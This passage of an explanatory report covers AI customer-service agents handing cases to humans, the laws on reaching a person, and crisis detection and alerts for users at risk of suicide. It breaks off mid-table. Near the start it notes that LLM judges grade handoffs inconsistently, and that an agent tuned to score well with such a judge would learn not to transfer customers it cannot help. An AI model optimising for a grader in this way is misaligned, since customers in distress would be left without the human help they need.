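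Agents can do well when the task is narrow. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers in a regulated industry and directs them to the right team. In testing, more than 90% of its handoffs were needed, and it handed off more than 90% of the customers who needed a person. If 100 of 1,000 customers need a person, an agent at exactly 90% on both measures would miss ten of them and send ten others to a representative unnecessarily. The ten needless handoffs would waste about $60 of staff time at the prices above, but the ten missed ones could be far more serious if those customers are in distress.

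Automated grading can make agents look worse at handoffs than they are. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) found that two language models used as judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, graded correct handoffs inconsistently. In one type of case, the agent found that a customer's SIM card was locked and transferred the customer to a person because it could not unlock the card. The judges sometimes counted this as a success and sometimes as a failure, even for similar conversations and identical instructions. Hard cases need a person more often, so the error affects them most. A company that tuned its agent to score well with such a judge would be training it not to transfer customers it cannot help.

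## Passing a conversation to a human representative

Once an agent has decided that a case needs a person, it must transfer both the customer and the facts to that person. Suppose a man returns a $480 coffee machine to an online shop. The shop refunds $330 and keeps $150 because its warehouse noted a cracked water tank. He writes to the shop's agent that the tank was intact when he packed it. The agent can explain refunds but has no authority to overrule the warehouse, so it must hand him over to a human representative.

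### The steps of a handoff

The agent should first tell the user that it is passing the case to a person, and why. An explanation such as "Only our staff can change an inspection result" saves the user from arguing with a program that cannot help. Xu recommends explaining every handoff and argues that this builds trust, but the experiment behind the recommendation did not measure trust.

Customers need to know how long they will wait for a representative, and an average can mislead them. Suppose that half of customers wait less than 4 minutes and nine in ten wait less than 12. If the agent promises 4 minutes, half of them will wait longer than it said, but if it says "usually under 12 minutes", only one in ten will. The agent should also offer a call at a set time, so that customers don't have to watch a chat window.

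The representative then needs a record of the case. Xu would include the whole conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task when the agent stopped, and what triggered the handoff. The record should also list anything the agent promised, since the company may have to honour it, as Air Canada did.

| What the record holds | In this case |
|---|---|
| The request in the customer's words | "The tank was in one piece when I packed it. I want the other $150." |
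| What the agent did | Found the return and the inspection note, and offered a $20 voucher, which he declined |
| What failed | The warehouse's photo would not open |
| What the agent promised | That a person would look at the photo |
| Why it passed the case on | Only staff can change an inspection result |
| Suggestion from the agent, not a decision | Check whether the photo shows damage to the box |

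The suggestion comes last, under its own label, so that the representative sees the facts first and doesn't mistake a guess for company policy.

Somebody has to remain responsible for the case until a representative accepts it. If nobody accepts it within, say, ten minutes, the software should alert a supervisor and tell the customer about the delay. CHAP, the draft standard by Shahid and colleagues for work that people and agents share, records each handoff as an event, so a company can later check who held the case at any given time.

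A representative can accept a case without understanding it. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, looked at how the documentation of three customer service products describes the transfer. Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends the representative the conversation history and relevant stored details. Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary of what it tried. Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full history when it escalates an email, and the representative replies in the same thread. All three pass on the context, but Zhu and colleagues found no mention of a check that the representative had understood it. Companies that use these products may have added their own checks.

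Zhu and colleagues propose testing a handover by asking the recipients to explain the scope of the work, apply what they know and identify open questions. That suits a transfer between teams of specialists but is too slow for a $150 refund. The representative can open with: "You packed the machine with the tank intact, and you'd like the remaining $150. Is that right?" The customer is the best judge of whether this is correct, and he can see that he won't have to start again.

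Zhu and colleagues caution that a successful readback does not prove full understanding. A representative could repeat the summary without having opened the inspection note. Clicking a button marked "I have read the record" is even weaker evidence, and Shahid and colleagues concede that CHAP cannot stop someone from approving work they have not read.

Finally, the representative should decide whether the agent will rejoin the conversation. It could be useful for confirming the payment or answering a question about when the money will arrive. But only one of them should write to the customer at a time, and the customer should know which one is writing. The agent should also treat the representative's decision as applying only to that case. If the representative refunds the $150 as a gesture of goodwill, that does not permit the agent to do the same for the next customer.

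### Mistakes that travel with the summary

A busy representative will read a two-line summary before a 40-message conversation, and may never open the conversation. If the agent misunderstood the customer, its summary will probably repeat the misunderstanding. If a customer says his tank isn't cracked, the summary "Customer reports cracked tank and requests full refund" would turn his denial into an admission. The representative might then refuse the refund and, when the customer objects, suspect him of changing his story.

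An agent can also make up missing facts. In the customer service tests by Deng, Li and colleagues, one model invented a reason why a service had been removed from a customer's account. A customer might doubt such an explanation in a chat, but in a handoff record it would look like something the agent had established.

Summaries can also be out of date. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a page about a new California law on customer service, opens with a summary marked as verified on 30 September 2026. According to the summary, the law allows the state's attorney general to write regulations. An earlier version of the bill did, as the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows, but the final text does not. The summary also mentions a duty to offer human support within 15 minutes but omits the alternative of an appointment. The final text is further down the same page, but it is 1,829 words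 long, and many readers will stop at the summary.

Whether a representative should read the whole conversation depends on how much a mistake costs. In the warranty example, a representative's time cost $6 per case and a wrong answer cost $40. If a case takes 12 minutes, each minute costs 50 cents. Suppose the conversation takes four minutes to read and the summary half a minute. Reading the whole conversation then costs an extra $1.75, which is worthwhile if it prevents a wrong answer in more than about 4% of cases (1.75 ÷ 40).

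Designers can make the agent's summary easier to check. Software can copy amounts and dates directly from the order system so that the language model cannot get them wrong. Each remaining statement can link to the message it is based on, so the representative needs only a few seconds to check the one that decides the case. The agent can also show the customer the summary before the transfer and ask for corrections.

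### Consulting staff without a transfer

Sometimes the agent needs only one answer from a member of staff and can handle the rest itself. CHAP has a "whisper" for this, a short question with a deadline, a limited form of answer and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. Shahid and colleagues give the examples of asking whether to refund or replace an item, and which order to cancel when the request is ambiguous. In the coffee machine case, the agent could ask a warehouse employee whether the photo shows damage to the box, with "yes", "no" and "unclear" as the possible answers, and the customer would stay in the same conversation.

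A whisper takes less staff time than a transfer, but it interrupts someone. Suppose that the answer takes one minute and the employee needs another two to get back to other work. At 50 cents a minute, that is $1.50, compared with $6 for a transfer. If the answer settles the case with probability *s*, and the agent transfers the customer otherwise, asking first costs on average

1.50 + (1 − *s*) × 6

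This is less than $6 whenever *s* is above 0.25, a threshold that is easy to meet when a fact is missing. When a customer wants someone to reconsider a refusal, *s* may be close to zero, and the question would only delay the transfer.

The employee who answers a whisper also sees the case as the agent presents it. If the agent asks, "Refuse a full refund for a damaged return?", most people would say yes, because the question assumes what the customer disputes. A full transfer is safer when the disagreement is about what happened, since the representative can hear the customer's account directly.

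The default action also matters, because nobody may answer in time on a busy day. For a disputed refund, "keep the case open" is a better default than "refuse", which could deny a customer the refund only because staff were too busy to respond.

### Queues, nights and the hardest cases

Waiting times grow much faster than the number of cases once representatives are nearly always busy. Suppose that ten representatives take 12 minutes per case on average. The standard formula for such queues gives these waits:

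| Cases per hour | Share of time representatives are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 2.5 minutes |
| 45 | 90% | 8 minutes |
| 48 | 96% | 26 minutes |

An increase from 45 to 48 cases an hour, or about 7%, more than triples the wait. A company that hires just enough people for an average hour will therefore have long queues whenever demand rises a little. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that nobody gives up waiting. In practice some people do give up, which shortens the queue for everyone else but leaves their own problems unsolved.

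Companies can also overestimate how much work an agent saves. Suppose that 80 of every 100 cases are easy and take a representative 5 minutes each, while the other 20 are hard and take 20 minutes each. All 100 cases take 800 minutes. If an agent resolves 75 of the easy ones, representatives handle a quarter as many cases, but those 25 take 425 minutes, more than half the original work. A company that cut three quarters of its representatives would have less than half the staff it needed.

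The work also changes for the representatives who remain. Easy cases give experienced staff a rest between difficult ones and give newcomers something to practise on. Without easy cases, representatives may spend the whole day with customers the agent has already failed to help. If a manager still expects a case every 8 minutes, the old average, they won't be able to keep up, because the new average is 17 minutes.

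At three in the morning, there may be no representative to take the case. The agent should say so instead of putting the customer in an unstaffed queue. It can arrange a call for the morning and, if it has permission, keep the problem from getting worse until then, for example by pausing the deadline for disputing the $150 deduction. Companies with offices in several time zones can pass the case to one that is open. CHAP uses the same kind of handoff for these transfers and for ordinary shift changes, so several people may have to use the record in turn.

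### Evidence from working customer service

AI can help a representative without taking over the conversation. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers as their company introduced a program that suggested replies. Workers with the program resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Customers also asked for a manager less often. This is good evidence for using AI to advise staff, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent replaces them, or when it handles the easy cases and leaves them the hard ones.

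Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known attempt to replace human representatives with an AI agent. In February 2024, it announced that its agent, built on OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna compared this to the work of 700 full-time employees. It reported that customers resolved their requests in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries.

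In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. The company began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible schedules, so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept expanding the agent, and in November 2025 it compared the agent's work to that of 853 employees and put the savings at $60 million. Klarna had added people to a service that remained mostly automated, though press coverage often described this as abandoning AI.

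All of these figures come from Klarna. The comparison with 700 employees may overstate the savings if it is based on the number of conversations, because an AI agent tends to resolve the easier ones. Easier conversations may also partly explain the shorter times.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course faster. In July 2025, it announced that it would cut 45 call centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and that managers were having to answer them. In August, the bank apologised, admitted that its assessment had been inadequate, and let the affected employees keep their jobs. As the calculation above shows, staff can receive fewer calls without having less work, but the bank did not publish enough data to tell whether that happened here.

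All of these cases involve models from 2025 or earlier, and current agents can probably resolve more conversations on their own. That would mean fewer handoffs, but the conversations left for people would be even harder.

### Legal rights to reach a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects people from decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. This is narrower than a right to talk to a human, which is how people sometimes describe Article 22.

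If the shop's agent alone refused the $150, the customer could argue that the refusal affected his legal right to the money. The shop could reply that the effect was too small to count. If he only wanted to know when his refund would arrive, Article 22 would not help him because there would be no decision to contest.

A company also can't satisfy Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an agent's suggestion might count as the decision if representatives almost always follow it. This is another reason to mark it as a suggestion and give representatives time to disagree.

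The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the proposal would replace the article's prohibition with a weaker rule. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft for discussion among member states, followed in February. EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a Council compromise appeared to have dropped the change. The existing wording applies unless an amendment takes effect.

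Europeans have also gained a more direct right to speak to a human. In July 2026, Meath Chronicle's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) reported new Irish rules for people shopping by phone, and Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (2026) attributed the change to the EU. The source is probably a 2023 directive that member states had to apply from 19 June 2026. It gives customers of financial services, such as loans and insurance, a right to human intervention when the seller uses online tools. They have this right before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. If so, the headlines are too broad, because the right doesn't cover ordinary goods such as coffee machines.

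Spain adopted a broader law in December 2025. It requires large companies to let customers speak to a person on request and to answer 95% of such calls within three minutes on average. Companies had a year to adapt, which ends this month.

The European Commission published its latest proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on 11 November. It targets practices such as manipulative design. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations in the proposal but notes that Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so the proposal gives customers no rights for now.

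The most detailed law in the United States is California's AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a chatbot as a human, and during business hours they must let customers ask for a person through ordinary commands or menu choices. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. After that, they must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour.

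The ban on posing as a human rules out a practice that can increase sales. In a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) found that chatbots sold as much by phone as skilled workers did, but that purchases fell by almost 80% when the chatbot identified itself as one at the start of the call. These were sales calls, and customers seeking a refund may care less about whether they are dealing with a chatbot.

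Enforcement of AB 1609 may be weak. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, and a business meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable methods designed to comply. The penalty is at most $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The text does not specify whether each delayed customer counts as a separate violation. If so, 100 delayed customers could cost a company up to $995,000, but if a year of long queues counts as a single first violation, the maximum is only $5,000. A commenter on Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) predicts that companies will schedule a call for the next day and then claim that the customer didn't answer. A log of attempted calls would help settle such disputes.

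US federal law gives customers no general right to reach a human representative. Two senators proposed a bill in 2025 that would have required call centres to disclose the use of AI and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2026 analysis of AB 1609, *Customer service chatbots*, describes the federal efforts as unsuccessful so far. Elliott (2026), a consumer advocate, contrasts the states' laws with federal inaction in the column *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*.

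### The dispute over cost

The companies' case begins with cost. In 2019, the research firm Gartner estimated that a contact with a person cost $8.01 on average, compared with about 10 cents for self-service. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) also acknowledges that chatbots answer routine questions quickly and around the clock. Requiring companies to offer human representatives reduces these benefits.

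Critics of AB 1609 objected to its details as well. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the response times in an early version too rigid. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, warned that the bill would raise costs, stress employees and worsen service. BSA's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026), a letter from the software industry, opposed applying the bill to services that businesses sell to each other. Legislators' changes to the bill met several of these objections.

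| Objection | Final law |
|---|---|
| Five minutes is too rigid (Reason Foundation) | 15 minutes or an appointment, with a good-faith standard |
| The bill covers free services (CalChamber) | It covers only services that customers pay for |
| It is unclear who counts as a Californian (CalChamber) | The address on the customer's account decides |
| The bill covers services between businesses (BSA) | Lines solely for business-to-business use are exempt |

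Supporters reply that automation shifts part of the burden to customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argues that a company saves money while its customers waste time on problems a person could resolve in five minutes. A coalition of unions adds that people lose hours of work, and that failing to reach a pharmacist could harm someone's health. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, also has an interest in preserving its members' jobs, but customers still lose that time.

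The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because customers can have a right to reach a person while an agent still handles everyone who is happy with it. Using Gartner's figures, 100 contacts with people cost $801. If an agent resolves 70 and passes the other 30 to people, the total is about $250. Even if those 30 are hard cases that each cost twice as much, the total is about $490, so the company still saves almost 40%.

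The savings disappear if nearly everybody asks for a person right away. In a company's survey of 594 consumers, cited by the Senate committee, 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only about 23% of all respondents would wait more than five minutes. Many people would therefore try the agent first if they were given an honest estimate of the wait. But a company would also be tempted to let its queue grow until customers gave up, and a right to reach a person would not prevent that without a time limit.

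## When a user may be in danger

Suppose the woman with the dentist's appointment writes to her assistant at midnight, "Cancel everything after Friday. Nobody will need me." She may have lost her job, or she may be thinking of suicide. The agent can't hear her voice or see whether someone is with her, and it may not know where she is.

In the earlier examples, silence had a value of 0, and another option was better only if its value was positive. Here, the user could die if the agent stays silent or cancels her appointments without comment. An ordinary handoff doesn't solve the problem either, because representatives who deal with refunds are rarely trained to help someone in danger, and she may be writing to a program because she doesn't want to tell a person.

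Some dangers are easier to handle because the user will probably welcome help. If a customer tells a shop's agent that his new heater makes him dizzy, he may be breathing carbon monoxide. The agent should tell him to get outside and call the emergency number before it discusses a refund. Companies and legislators have concentrated on suicide and self-harm, where the person may not want help.

### Detecting danger in text

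Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts. It also flags fiction about suicide or self-harm, so a novelist will sometimes see a helpline banner she doesn't need.

One message is often not enough to tell whether a user is in danger. A request that looks ordinary can be a warning sign if the user showed signs of distress earlier, perhaps in a different conversation. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of such signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could make ChatGPT treat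 a harmless request as a warning sign.

### Responding in the conversation

The assistant could hold off on the cancellations and ask the woman directly whether she is thinking of suicide. If she answers that she has been laid off, the question has taken only a few seconds of her time. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies, and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked, although people often fear that the question will plant the idea. The questions in those studies were designed and asked by people rather than chatbots, but the finding suggests that asking directly is a reasonable default.

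OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage people in distress to contact a helpline, emergency services or someone they trust, and to refuse requests for self-harm instructions. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would send conversations showing acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which follows safety guidelines more consistently.

OpenAI's own tests show improvement. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, chosen because models tended to fail them. An updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91%, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared 630 responses found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. However, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of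 the time across all the mental health topics they rated, so the 91% score depends partly on whose standard the test applies. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations where the risk of suicide or self-harm emerged gradually. It gave no starting rate, so the figure doesn't show how many unsafe responses remain.

Outside researchers have found that chatbots handle questions about suicide better when the risk is very high or very low than when it is in between. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain, Cantor and colleagues had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions with very high risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those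 with very low risk. Between those two levels, the degree of risk made no clear difference to whether a chatbot answered.

Smaller products did much worse. *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, 2025) tested 29 chatbots with messages from a simulated user whose suicide risk rose step by step. None met the original criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a relaxed standard, and the rest fell short, often because they failed to give an emergency number. Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced.

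A more recent assessment of Claude found the same weakness in the middle range. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates products for families, reported that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. However, it found that Claude could not reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere. Claude is meant for adults, and Common Sense Media advises teenagers not to use it for emotional support.

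### Offering a crisis line

Claude's banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline number or resources for the user's country. People in the United States can call or text 988, the national Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. For other countries, Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* points to a directory maintained by ThroughLine, a company that specialises in crisis support. It also mentions a free safety plan. ChatGPT also shows local helplines.

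In customer service terms, a helpline banner defers to a person without handing off the conversation. The helpline worker receives no record of the conversation, and the agent can't tell whether the user called. The agent should therefore keep talking to her, ask whether she has been able to reach someone, and suggest another option if she hasn't.

Evidence about the helpline itself is encouraging. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) cites a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that linked the launch of 988 to 11% fewer youth suicides than projected, or nearly 4,400 fewer deaths over 18 months. Lines for Life is a crisis organisation with an interest in the result, and other changes over the same period could explain part of it. The study also did not measure what happens when a chatbot mentions 988.

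In a randomised trial, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Some users received only a referral to crisis services. Others also answered a brief automated questionnaire about what might stop them from using one, and received a response to their concerns. The second group was 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service. The trial relied on self-reports and predates today's chatbots, but it suggests that an agent should ask what is holding the user back instead of repeating the referral.

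### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is at risk, and a detector flags 90% of these users but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The table below shows the results for a million users. The last row adds a human reviewer who confirms 90% of the correct alerts and mistakenly confirms 5% of the wrong ones.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
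| All users | 1,000 | 999,000 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 810 | 500 | 62% |

Eleven in twelve of the detector's alerts are wrong because so few users are at risk, even though the detector seems accurate. For half of its alerts to be right, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 safe users.

These invented rates are close to a real one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 12% of the detector's alerts would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

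How much this matters depends on what the alert triggers. Suppose a banner does 1 point of harm when it is unneeded and 99 points of good when it is needed. By the threshold rule from earlier in the report, harm ÷ (harm + gain), it is worth showing whenever the chance that it is needed is above 1%, so an 8% chance is enough. If an unneeded message to someone's parents does 25 points of harm and a needed one does 100 points of good, the threshold is 20%. The detector alone doesn't reach that threshold, but the detector and the reviewer together do.

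The average correct alert gains much less than a life saved, because most people with suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide and an alert won't prevent every attempt. Someone who counted every correct alert as a life saved would greatly overestimate the gain and accept the 8%.

Human review also has limits. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 0.15% of them was 1.2 million people a week. Reviewing each case for five minutes would take 100,000 hours, the work of 2,500 full-time reviewers. A company has to select the most serious cases before a person sees any of them, and it can also miss people at that stage.

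### Alerting a parent, a chosen contact or the authorities

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an alert that adults can opt into. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. The process then runs as follows:

1. Software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation first.
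3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case, aiming to finish in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It includes no details or transcripts of the chat.

The user has agreed to the alert in advance, and a person checks it before it goes out. Its main weakness is that it doesn't help people who have nobody to name as a contact, and they may be at greater risk. An hour's wait can also be too long in an emergency, so ChatGPT directs users to crisis lines and emergency services in the meantime.

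OpenAI can alert parents to signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. It has been more reluctant to involve the authorities. In August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would contact the authorities if a user under 18 was in imminent danger and it could not reach the parents.

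Anthropic's published protocol also covers warnings from outside the conversation, such as a report from another user. Staff then follow internal procedures to judge how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is and decide how to respond.

### Legal duties

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The law bars operators from offering such a chatbot without a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Bots used only for customer service are exempt, so the shop's agent has no duty under this law to the man with the heater.

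Twelve states had similar laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). All twelve laws require detection and referral, but only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then. New York's took effect in November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) sets out what Washington's will require.

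| Law | Duties begin | What it requires for a user in danger |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Refer the user, and from July 2027 report the number of referrals each year |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Detect and refer, and publish information on the previous year's referrals |
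| Oregon, SB 1546 | 2027 | Detect and refer, and intervene further if the user still expresses suicidal thoughts |
| California, SB 1119 | July 2027 | If a child is in imminent danger, notify a linked parent or give direct access to a crisis line |

Regulators who count referrals can see how often chatbots gave out a phone number, but not whether anyone called it. An operator with an oversensitive detector would report more referrals than one that better identified the people who needed them.

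SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), when a threat is credible and imminent, operators can instead offer the child a quick way to connect with 988 or an equivalent line. If they notify a parent, they must tell the child, and they may not notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

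The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a broader earlier draft, which required notice to linked parents within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm, including financial harm and invasions of privacy. That requirement would have produced many more alerts, and parents who receive too many may stop taking them seriously.

Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. These include turning off push notifications by default, which stops most messages meant to draw a child back to the app.

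California legislators also considered requiring human review of the conversation. Under a bill described in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a chatbot would have stopped its normal replies after a second credible crisis statement within 72 hours and shown crisis resources until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The bill set no deadline for that review, so a user who wrote at night might have lost the only conversation she was willing to have. The bill's author cancelled its last scheduled hearing in June 2026.

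More rules are coming. In October, New York's governor signed a second law, which from January 2027 bars chatbots designed to encourage self-harm in minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills this year and also follows bills in Congress. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that required a person to take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide and the company to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

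### The dispute over alerting others without consent

The argument for alerts is that a referral depends on the user acting on it, and the user may be in no state to do so. Adam Raine's parents' lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both statements are accurate, OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected the risk and referred him to help, but nobody who could have gone to his room was told. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, quotes Adam's parents calling Adam's Law "a serious and much needed step forward".

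Supporters can also point out that therapists may break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, and that a company that invites people to confide in its product takes on some of the same duty. However, a therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions before calling anyone. Therapists also usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session, but many chatbot users don't know who might read their messages.

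A wrong alert can do lasting harm. An alert to a teenager's parents may reveal that she is gay or has been writing about abuse at home. Even if it contains no transcript, they will ask what she wrote. A police visit can frighten someone who was only writing a story. Adam's Law makes an exception for children whom a notification would endanger, but the operator often won't know enough about the family to apply it.

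Alerts may also discourage people from confiding. Ford and colleagues (1997) had 562 California high school students listen to a recording of a medical visit. Of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard no mention of it. If chatbot alerts had the same effect, about one in six of the teenagers who would have confided would keep quiet, and so get neither a referral nor an alert. Alerts would still do more good than harm if they helped each of the other five by more than a fifth of what each silent teenager lost. This calculation leaves out the harm from wrong alerts, and teenagers may react more strongly to a chatbot that reports to their parents than to a doctor who makes no promise.

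A company can avoid much of the conflict over alerting someone about an adult user by inviting her to name a contact when she signs up, while she is well, and explaining what would trigger a message. If she declines, the agent can still ask about suicide, offer a helpline and stay in the conversation. Alerting someone against her wishes is hard to justify when only a detector has flagged the conversation, but the case is much stronger when a trained reviewer has read it and found a specific, imminent plan. The case for telling a child's parent is stronger still, if a person has checked the alert and the child knew from the start that a parent could be told.

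## Trust that is too high or too low

Approval prompts, plan reviews and human moderators depend on a person to catch the agent's mistakes. Suppose the woman with the dentist's appointment has used her assistant for three months without a problem. She no longer checks her calendar before accepting its suggestions, so she agrees when it proposes a new appointment on a public holiday. Her colleague, whose assistant once emailed the wrong client, now dismisses everything it suggests, including a warning that his passport expires before his next trip.

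### When trust is appropriate

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is a behavior, and it depends on more than trust. She may trust an agent but do the job herself because it is quicker, or doubt the agent but accept its answer because she is busy.

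Trust is appropriate when it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See call this match calibration, a term also used for how well an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Overtrust exceeds the agent's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. Trust can also be right on average but wrong for particular tasks, in which case it lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time about meeting times and 71% of the time about refund rules. Someone who expects it to be right 85% of the time about both will check its answers about meeting times too often and its answers about refund rules too rarely.

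People trusted automation too much or too little long before language models existed. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice that the navigation system was faulty, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Over-reliance means accepting an agent's output or action when it is wrong and a check would have shown it. Under-reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it, means rejecting correct advice. The same people often do both. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. Participants rejected 28% of the correct advice and accepted 61% of the wrong advice. Even if every rejection of wrong advice led to the right answer, they were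 right only 64% of the time. Rejecting correct advice caused more errors here than accepting wrong advice did, and participants would have done better by accepting everything.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

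Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment from the late 1990s in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. For half the students, an automated aid announced these events and said what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six.

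| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
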